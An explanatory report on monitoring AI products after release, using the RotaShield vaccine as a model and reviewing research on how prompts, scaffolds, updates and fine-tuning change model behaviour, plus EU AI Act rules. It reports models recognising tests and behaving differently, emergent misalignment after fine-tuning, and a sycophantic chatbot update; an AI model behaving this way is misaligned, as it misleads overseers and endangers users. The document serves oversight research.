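# Post-market surveillance for AI models whose behaviour changes with prompts and fine-tuning

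## What post-market surveillance is and what it assumes about a product

Post-market surveillance means collecting and acting on evidence about a product's safety after people have begun to use it. Makers and regulators of medicines, medical devices and vehicles have done it for decades, and lawmakers are now extending it to artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, calls the selling company's part of this work "post-market monitoring". Surveillance follows a check before sale. For a drug, that check is a regulator's approval based on clinical trials. For many other products in the EU, it is a conformity assessment, which establishes that the product meets the legal requirements.

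Trials cannot reveal all of a medicine's side effects because they are small and controlled. According to *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a new medicine reaches the market after tests on relatively few patients, whom researchers select carefully and follow closely for a limited time. Then far more people take it, for longer and together with other medicines. EMA notes elsewhere that some side effects are so rare that they may appear only after tens or hundreds of thousands of people have used the product.

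### The cycle in one vaccine

RotaShield, a vaccine against the rotavirus infection that causes gastroenteritis in infants, was withdrawn fourteen months after it was approved. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines had found some cases of intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself. It developed in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and a closer review found no causal link. RotaShield went on sale in August 1998 with intussusception listed on its package insert as a possible side effect.

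Reports from the field went to VAERS, a national database that CDC runs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. VAERS is passive, meaning that it relies on people to send in reports. Manufacturers must pass on every adverse event they hear of, while doctors and families may report what they see. In July 1999, CDC reported that VAERS had received 15 cases of intussusception in vaccinated infants by early that month. Fifteen cases prove little by themselves, since one child in every 2,000 to 3,000 has such a blockage before the age of one even without the vaccine, but they were enough to raise suspicion. CDC asked doctors and parents that July to postpone vaccination, according to its *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*.

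Two investigations then compared the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected without it, a comparison the reports lacked. The risk was 20 to 30 times the usual level in the two weeks after a first dose and 3 to 7 times the usual level after a second, with no increase after a third. CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two additional cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. In October 1999 the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

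The trials before approval could easily have missed the added risk, because only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. If a product adds a risk *p* for each person, the chance that *n* people show no additional case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 7,000 infants, that chance is about 50% when the added risk is 1 in 10,000, and about 25% when it is 2 in 10,000. Even if an additional case had occurred, researchers would have had to distinguish it from the two to four cases expected anyway in a group of this size during the first year of life.

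The last step of the cycle is to assess the next product better. RotaTeq, a later rotavirus vaccine, was tested in a trial of 71,725 infants, nearly five times as many as in the 27 earlier trials combined. The trial showed no statistically significant risk of intussusception (Damlo, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*, 2007). Even so, surveillance in several countries later found 1 to 6 additional cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The larger trial reduced how much harm could go unnoticed, but it still missed some.

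### What has to be true for this to work

The investigators took three facts about vaccines for granted. Every dose was the same product, so cases in different states counted as evidence about the same thing. The maker knew what it had sold and to whom. And someone could locate the faulty units and correct them or, as here, stop their use, since every clinic could learn from a single announcement naming the brand which vaccine to stop giving.

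*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes conditions of this sort. The paper is about approval regulation, in which a regulator can veto a product based on tests, but much of what it describes also applies after a product is sold. A drug regulator deals with an identifiable molecule and an identifiable firm behind it. It can combine the experience of thousands of patients because the product and their experiences are similar enough to compare. Some of these conditions exist because of the law, which requires a US company to register a drug before testing it on people. Lawmakers might create similar conditions for AI, and Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they are not offering an impossibility result.

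The conditions don't hold perfectly for medicines either. Nobody knows exactly how many infants received RotaShield, but this did little harm because the investigators could count the vaccinated children within the populations they studied. Follow-up can also be slow. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that, five years after approval, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The cycle can tolerate some weakness in these conditions, but with language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots, all of them weaken at once.

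### The layers of a language model product

A product of this kind has nothing that corresponds neatly to the molecule. It consists of layers, and different people control them.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the trained network, which fix the model | The company that trained it, unless it publishes them |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights | The original developer, or a customer adapting the model |
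| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own message | The firm that builds the product, often together with the business using it |
| Scaffolding and tools | Software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can act as an agent | The firm that builds the product, and whoever runs the databases and services it connects to |
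| User's context | The conversation so far, along with any documents in it | The user, and anyone whose text the tools bring in |

The model is the trained network alone. A system is the model plus the instructions, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. A *configuration* is everything that determines the system's behaviour at one moment: the weights, system prompt, tools, settings, filters and the software that serves the model. It excludes the user's context, which is what the system responds to.

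The FDA lists much the same changes for medical devices. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of a paper the agency published that August, mentions changes to the underlying model, prompts, retrieval (how the software looks up documents), guardrails, orchestration logic and interface.

Altering these layers is cheap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research estimating that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. When the paper was written, the Hugging Face Hub, a site where developers share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified copies of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

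### One assistant, followed through the chain

Suppose a software firm sells a customer-service assistant to household appliance retailers. The firm pays a large developer for access to a model, fine-tunes it on old support chats through the developer's hosted service, writes a system prompt, and connects the result to product manuals and order records. Two hundred retailers sign up, and each can add its own instructions. In regulatory terms, the software firm is a downstream modifier of the developer's model and the provider of the assistant, and the retailers are the assistant's deployers.

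A customer writes that the cooker has gone out and the kitchen smells of gas. The reply gives steps for relighting the burner.

The software firm tested one configuration before launch, in March, with its own prompt. This retailer has since added a line about settling queries without an engineer's visit where possible. Other retailers have plugged in their own manuals, and the developer has updated the hosted model once. With two hundred sets of instructions and two versions of the model, up to 400 configurations have gone out under a single product name. If a second retailer hears a similar complaint, it may come from the same fault or a different one. Most of the differences between configurations may not matter, but until someone measures which ones do, adding the complaints together is guesswork. Carpenter and Ezell make the general point that the more varied the systems, the harder it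 is to judge how far a new finding about one applies to the rest.

The information a maker would need is split among the companies in the chain. The retailer has the complaint but probably not the version number of the model. The software firm has a customer list and perhaps the logs. The developer knows that it sells to the software firm, but may have no idea that anyone is asking about gas cookers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relays the observation that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and shares what it learns. It adds that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent. The host of a model processes the conversations, but *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected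 Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that its customers often expect it not to look at them. If the software firm had instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, the developer would have had no logs and might never have learned that the firm existed.

Someone then has to find the cause. Fine-tuning may have made the model less cautious; Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data did this unintentionally. The cause may also be the retailer's line about engineers, a wrong page in a manual, the developer's update, or chance. Each cause except chance has a different remedy, sometimes in the hands of a different company. Once a company knows what to change in a hosted product, it can change it for every user within the hour, without the recall a vaccine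 would need. But if the developer corrects the shared weights, the correction also reaches every other product that runs on them, including products that were working well.

### Three kinds of variation

The assistant's behaviour can vary even when nobody has changed its configuration. Language model outputs usually involve some randomness, so the same question can get different replies on different days. Earlier messages can also affect the reply, so a customer who mentions the smell of gas at once may fare better than one who mentions it after twenty messages about a delivery. This variation resembles patients' different reactions to the same drug, and it can be measured the same way, by sampling enough conversations and counting the bad ones. Measuring it is harder for an assistant because users can ask it anything, whereas drug regulators know most of the places to look for harm, above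 all the liver. Rao and colleagues also report that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so tests before release may sample behaviour that users never encounter.

When a provider changes a configuration itself, it knows what it changed and when, and can compare behaviour before and after. The nearest equivalent in medicine would be a new formula sold under the old label. Such changes are frequent. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* draws on 143 changelogs that five large developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. The analysts judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm, and that 4.8% were mainly about safety and security. The larger figure includes new features and launches on new platforms, so it measures how often developers widened what a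 model could do or whom it reached, and is weak evidence of how often anyone came to harm. But some updates do go wrong. OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot sycophantic, to the point of congratulating a user who had written about stopping medication.

The developer lacks that comparison when the software firm fine-tunes the model or the retailer adds its extra line. The software firm has the same problem when the developer releases an update that it considers routine and doesn't announce. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists such third-party updates among the sources of change that worry the agency. A partial remedy is to record which version of the model produced each output, as *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* recommends for clinical use.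 This helps whoever keeps the log, but it doesn't help a developer foresee what thousands of strangers will do to its model, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any developer can. They also found few verifiable cases of harm from such modifications, and suggest this may be because the causal link is hard to prove. Modifications may seldom hurt anyone, or they may be hurting people in ways that nobody can trace.

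### What to ask of surveillance

No firm can test two hundred retailers' instructions against every future update, so it is tempting to test less beforehand and monitor more closely afterwards. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA raises the question of whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for more monitoring once it is in use. The manufacturer would test the finished device as configured for real use, not the underlying model in isolation. Crowell & Moring explain that monitoring after sale could combine repeat tests against fixed thresholds, clinicians' review of sampled conversations, and checks for declining performance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency also wants to hear how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of a model they do not own. FDA's *Considerations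 for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the approach has no track record.

RotaShield is close to the best case for this kind of trade-off. The trials missed a harm that affected one or two in 10,000 infants, but surveillance caught it within a year, and nearly all the infants who fell ill could recover fully with prompt treatment. The vaccine stayed the same throughout that year, whereas the configuration of an AI model that caused harm may be gone before the first report arrives. It is therefore an open question how far surveillance can make up for what an assessment before sale cannot cover.

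## How much behaviour changes with prompts, tools, updates and fine-tuning

The firm that sells the appliance assistant tested one configuration and has up to 400 in use. How much that matters depends on how far changing one part of a system alters its behaviour. Researchers have measured this for most of the parts, usually one at a time, and found effects ranging from no detectable change to tens of percentage points. Some of the largest effects come from how the researchers scored the answers, so the scoring needs as much attention as the model.

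### Wording and layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts (colons, line breaks, capital letters and list numbering). For each of 53 tasks with checkable answers, they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, the gap on one task reached 76 points. The effect persisted in larger models and with more worked examples in the prompt. A layout's score on one model only weakly predicted its score on another, so no one could draw up a general list of good layouts.

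Some of the measured variation between prompts came from bad marking. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 12 prompt templates. Rigid scoring rules often failed to credit correct answers that were phrased unexpectedly. When a second language model judged the answers by their meaning, the differences between templates shrank substantially.

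Newer models still react to small changes, though. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unaltered question to the worst variant of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
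|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so an average typo has a smaller effect. The team also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and ran each test only once, so some of the variation is due to chance. Still, only the typo column stays high for every model, which matters because a customer reporting a gas smell is likely to make typos.

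The position of an instruction in a prompt can matter as much as its content. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small open-weight models on five benchmarks and reports that moving the task instruction within the prompt changed classification accuracy by tens of points. Larger models in the set were not reliably more stable. A retailer who adds a line to the assistant's instructions also chooses its position, probably without thinking about it.

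Rewording a harmful request can change whether a model responds safely. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. They sent all of them to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mean rate of unsafe replies across the models stayed between 8% and 13% for every form. But depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe reply in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

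To check whether this was just randomness, the team sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with the randomness setting at zero, and found no new failures in 370 requests. Rerunning the same questions therefore does not show how a model handles other wordings. Between 6% and 18% of harmless questions also flipped, getting an answer in their original form and a refusal in another. Flips in both directions help explain how an average can stay the same while the treatment of particular requests changes.

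A change in the test can also change a model's results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the tested models the same and varied only the instructions to the judging model, using 12 versions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the rate varied by more than 13 percentage points for four of the six models tested. A firm that compares its March and September figures has to use the same judging model and instructions both times, or it may mistake a change in its test for a change in the model.

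### Long conversations and what the system knows about the user

Most benchmarks consist of single questions, although most customers ask more than one. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which task performance fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. The model's own earlier replies seem to be part of the cause. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models given the whole conversation with the same models given the conversation without those replies. In 34 pairings of a model with a task, the model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in 5 it succeeded only with them. When its earlier replies were included, Mistral-7B, a small open model, tended to keep treating the task as incomplete at the last turn.

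The best evidence on safety comes from real transcripts. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, cut into stretches of up to 20 messages. Each tested model wrote the next reply, and another model scored it. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the reply failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. Adding 350 earlier messages before the same stretch raised the rate to 41.1%.

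Conversation length seems to matter apart from any bad replies in the history. After controlling for those replies, the researchers found that each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 points and the rate of replies that build a relationship with the user by about 6. They detected no effect on sycophancy or on direct help with harm. The judge's scores matched human labels only about 78% of the time, so shifts of a few points deserve caution, and the 18 people do not represent ordinary users well. Still, the experiment shows that a short test can understate how often a model behaves badly in a long conversation.

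Short tests can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 in conversations of up to 20 turns with 50 simulated psychiatric patients. The first breach of a boundary, typically a promise that the patient would definitely be fine, came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a fixed script and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the replies. A three-turn test would have ended before the average breach in both cases. GPT-5.2 played the patient, with instructions to push, and also served as the judge, so breaches with real patients may come later or not at all.

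Many products also carry information from one conversation to the next. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memories of harmless everyday life (routines, hobbies, work) and then made harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests without memory and with 24.5% to 29.3% when it had memory, depending on which of five memory systems was attached. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%, while GPT-4o mini's rose by only 4 to 7 percentage points from a higher start. The team attributes the increase to memories supplying an innocent reason for the request. Consistent with this, compliance rose mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme, such as money worries and financial crime. Adding a check for this kind of reasoning lowered the rates.

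The same reply can be less safe for one user than for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a judging model rate its safety with and without a description of the person asking. Advice that scored 5 out of 7 for a generic user scored 3 for a highly vulnerable one. Letting users mention some of their circumstances in the prompt did not close the gap. The exact scores depend on a judge that no panel of experts had validated, but the general point needs little proof. Advice to relight a burner, for example, is more dangerous for someone who has lost their sense of smell.

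### The software around the model

The published results disagree most on scaffolding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% on spatial biology problems with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% with an agent called Latch.

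Other teams have found that the choice of scaffold makes little difference. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, which their makers had tuned for those model families. Neither did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a Kimi model under three scaffolds on AI research tasks. The best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models ranked in the same order under each. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation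 in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

The most likely explanation is that the large gaps come from comparing a scaffold suited to the task with a minimal or general one, while the small gaps come from comparing scaffolds that are all good enough. Improvements in the models may also have narrowed the gaps. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o across scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because different teams built the scaffolds, which differ in many ways.

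Two scaffolds with the same score can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models under three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another (tokens are the units of text that models process and providers bill for). Each scaffold tended to fail in the same way with either model. With Goose, an agent that got stuck usually stopped. OpenHands-SDK more often produced a plausible wrong answer, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. A supervisor would therefore have to look for mistakes in OpenHands-SDK's answers, whereas Goose's failures would mostly be visible as unfinished work.

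*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison of how scaffolds affect safety. It tested six models on the same four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and a multi-agent design each lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 points. Map-reduce, which splits a question among several calls to the model and then merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points.

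Gringras found that splitting the question usually removed its answer options, so in most calls the models were answering an open question instead of a multiple-choice one. On otherwise identical questions, switching between the two formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the formats have to be marked differently. The 7.3 points therefore don't show that map-reduce made the models that much more dangerous. The average also hides opposite results on the sycophancy benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras argues for testing each configuration because nobody could have predicted either result from the average.

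A firm that tracks only refusals can wrongly conclude that its safeguards have failed. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests when asked directly, but only 8.7% when it ran inside an agent for drug research. Yet the share of attempts that obtained harmful help was also lower inside the agent, at 1.3% compared with 2.7%.

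### New versions from the provider

In 2023, a change in GPT-4 started the first widespread debate about drift, the change in a hosted model's behaviour over time. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

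The test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". By their account, neither version could really do the task, so the drop in score reflected a change in GPT-4's usual guess rather than a loss of ability.

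*Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reports that accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84% in the March version of the model to 51% in the June version. The June version therefore did about as well as a model that always gives the same answer, which would score 50% on an even mixture of the two. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the June version responding less to prompts that asked it to reason step by step. The model may have kept the ability but stopped using the method that brought it out.

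Users have reason to care about both a model's habits and its abilities. Lost ability is harder to repair, because rewording the prompt won't restore it, but software depends on habits. *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the fuller paper by the same researchers, covers eight tasks and reports that GPT-4 had also become worse at following simple formatting instructions. A program written to accept only "yes" breaks when it receives a paragraph, even a correct one. Similarly, the appliance assistant could switch from suggesting an engineer in uncertain cases to suggesting relighting the burner, without any change in its knowledge of cookers.

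More recent measurements show improvement across releases, with setbacks. When Moore and colleagues replayed their transcripts, they found delusion-linked replies in 32.3% of cases with GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% with the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% with GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the replies in the original transcripts, and 62.2% of those replies were sycophantic. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the rate was 35.5%. The team had picked these conversations because they had gone badly, so newly generated replies would be less sycophantic on average even if OpenAI had not changed the model. Any firm that replays its complaints after an update will see the same illusory improvement.

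Those comparisons rely on knowing which version produced which reply, and outsiders often don't know. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to examine how consumer chatbots answer health questions from different kinds of users. The products changed without version labels that the team could trace, and the team could not reliably reset the browser sessions. Access through a developer's interface is easier to control, but it may leave out the memory and personalisation that ordinary users get. Hospitals may also not know when a vendor has changed a model's weights, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*.

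### Further training

Williams and colleagues repeat the concern that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. This concern goes back to an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, then compared the models' replies to harmful requests before and after. Fine-tuning on one of these datasets, Alpaca, raised the rate of harmful replies from about 5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

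In *Emergent Misalignment* and later in *Nature*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some gave dangerous advice, for example, and some argued that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

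The control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code barely did when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security lesson. The effect apparently came from the deception the examples implied rather than from the flawed code itself. The 20% figure comes from a selected set of questions, and the rate was much lower on a broader set.

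Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models far smaller than GPT-4o on bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It also seems to be reversible. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

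It is harder to say what this means for the appliance assistant, because the researchers trained on deliberately bad data, whereas a firm's old support chats are mostly sound, with an unknown number of careless answers. Qi and colleagues' finding is closer to commercial practice, but their models are now several generations old. There is little direct evidence on models tuned for a profession. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, follows models through three turns of pressure. The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. For models specialised in medicine, it was below 4.0 by the third turn. A hospital would expect a medical product to score higher, but a gap between two groups of models does not prove that the medical training caused it.

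### Behaviour under test

Nearly all of these numbers come from tests, which some models can recognise. Gorijavolu and colleagues list this among the obstacles to independent evaluation, and there is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some evaluations, according to its September 2025 system card.

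It is unclear how much this distorts an ordinary safety score. The effect is probably small for typos and layouts, where the model has no obvious reason to behave differently, but it could be large for deception or sabotage, where test scenarios are often artificial and the test rewards good behaviour. A developer cannot simply subtract the bias, because measuring it would require knowing how the model behaves when unobserved, which is what the test was meant to reveal.

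### How much a larger test suite would help

Adding questions is the obvious response to unreliable scores, and there is a way to calculate how much it achieves. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, if someone repeats it with other tasks and other scaffolds. In simplified notation, their formula is:

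reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variation due to lasting differences between models, *T* is the variation from some models suiting particular tasks, *S* is the variation from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining variation. There are *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but does not change *S*/*s*.

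With invented values of *M* = 1, *T* = 4, *S* = 0.5 and *R* = 3.3, testing on 50 tasks with two scaffolds gives a reliability of 0.73. Infinitely many tasks would raise it to 0.80, while four scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.82. Hardy and colleagues calculated that, in the real data, unlimited extra tasks would add at most 0.097 to reliability where few scaffolds had been tried. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, already had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone. This supports testing the finished product, as the FDA's discussion paper proposes for medical devices.

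For the other sources of change, too, a test suite catches the kinds of variation it includes. Different wordings are easy to include. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, testing one form of each request exposed on average about 53% of the unsafe replies found by testing all five, and testing three forms exposed about 85%. Longer conversations, user profiles, stored memories and known scaffolds take more work to include, but a developer can add them before launch.

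These sources of variation are hard to test because they multiply. Five wordings, three conversation lengths, 200 sets of retailers' instructions and two versions of the model make 6,000 conditions for every question put to the appliance assistant. A random sample of these would give a good estimate of the average but would be much worse at finding a rare bad combination. If 3 of the 400 combinations of instructions and model version are dangerous and the firm tests 50 at random, it misses all three about 67% of the time.

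No sample of tests can include next month's update or a line that a retailer later adds to its prompt, so the firm can only retest once it learns of these changes. Adding more questions also does little to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, since a model that can recognise one artificial scenario may recognise a thousand. More realistic tests would help. Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations in theirs, but a developer can only collect such conversations once people are using the product.

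## What an assessment before sale covers and which changes reopen it

A law that relies on tests before launch also needs a rule for when to repeat them. The EU AI Act has one rule for "high-risk" systems and another for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Providers of high-risk systems must reassess them after changes they did not plan for that affect compliance or the system's purpose. For general-purpose models, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computation a change took.

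Most chatbots fall outside the stricter rule. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The appliance assistant is not part of any cooker, and customer service is not in Annex III. The software firm would therefore probably not need a conformity assessment or a monitoring plan under the Act, although a wrong answer about gas could kill someone. That would change if a manufacturer built the model into a cooker to decide when to shut off the gas, or if a retailer used the assistant to sort job applications.

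### What the provider documents and who checks it

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Before selling such a tool, the vendor must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include identifying and reducing risks, using suitable training data, building in automatic logging, writing instructions for the deployer and making human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

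The vendor records all this in technical documentation, which covers the system's version, how the vendor built it, any third-party model inside it, the test results, planned changes and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products.

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality system and documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An independent organisation called a notified body has to check some biometric systems and many products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The recruitment tool would therefore go on sale after only its vendor had assessed it, though authorities could demand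 the documents later.

The Act sets no numerical pass marks. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author keeps up to date. For now, a vendor can more easily show that it has a procedure for measuring accuracy than that its accuracy is good enough.

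### What "intended purpose" fixes

The assessment covers the system for its intended purpose. Under the Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In CERRE's example, the vendor assessed the tool for ranking candidates against a set competency profile for entry-level retail jobs, so the assessment is not evidence of how well the tool picks a finance director.

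CERRE points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice about how broadly to define the purpose. A vendor that defines it broadly has more to prove before launch, but fewer later changes will fall outside the assessment. A narrow definition leaves less to prove, but customers who want uses it doesn't cover may have to do their own assessment.

The maker of a general chatbot sells it for almost any use, and nobody has assessed it for a particular use, so there is no reference point to compare a changed version with.

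### Which changes reopen the assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that happens after the system has gone on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. The definition refers to compliance being "affected", not worsened, so even an improvement might count.

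Article 43(4) also has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Most language model products do not learn in this sense, because their weights stay the same until someone replaces them. Their providers can still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change that the provider foresaw in the first assessment.

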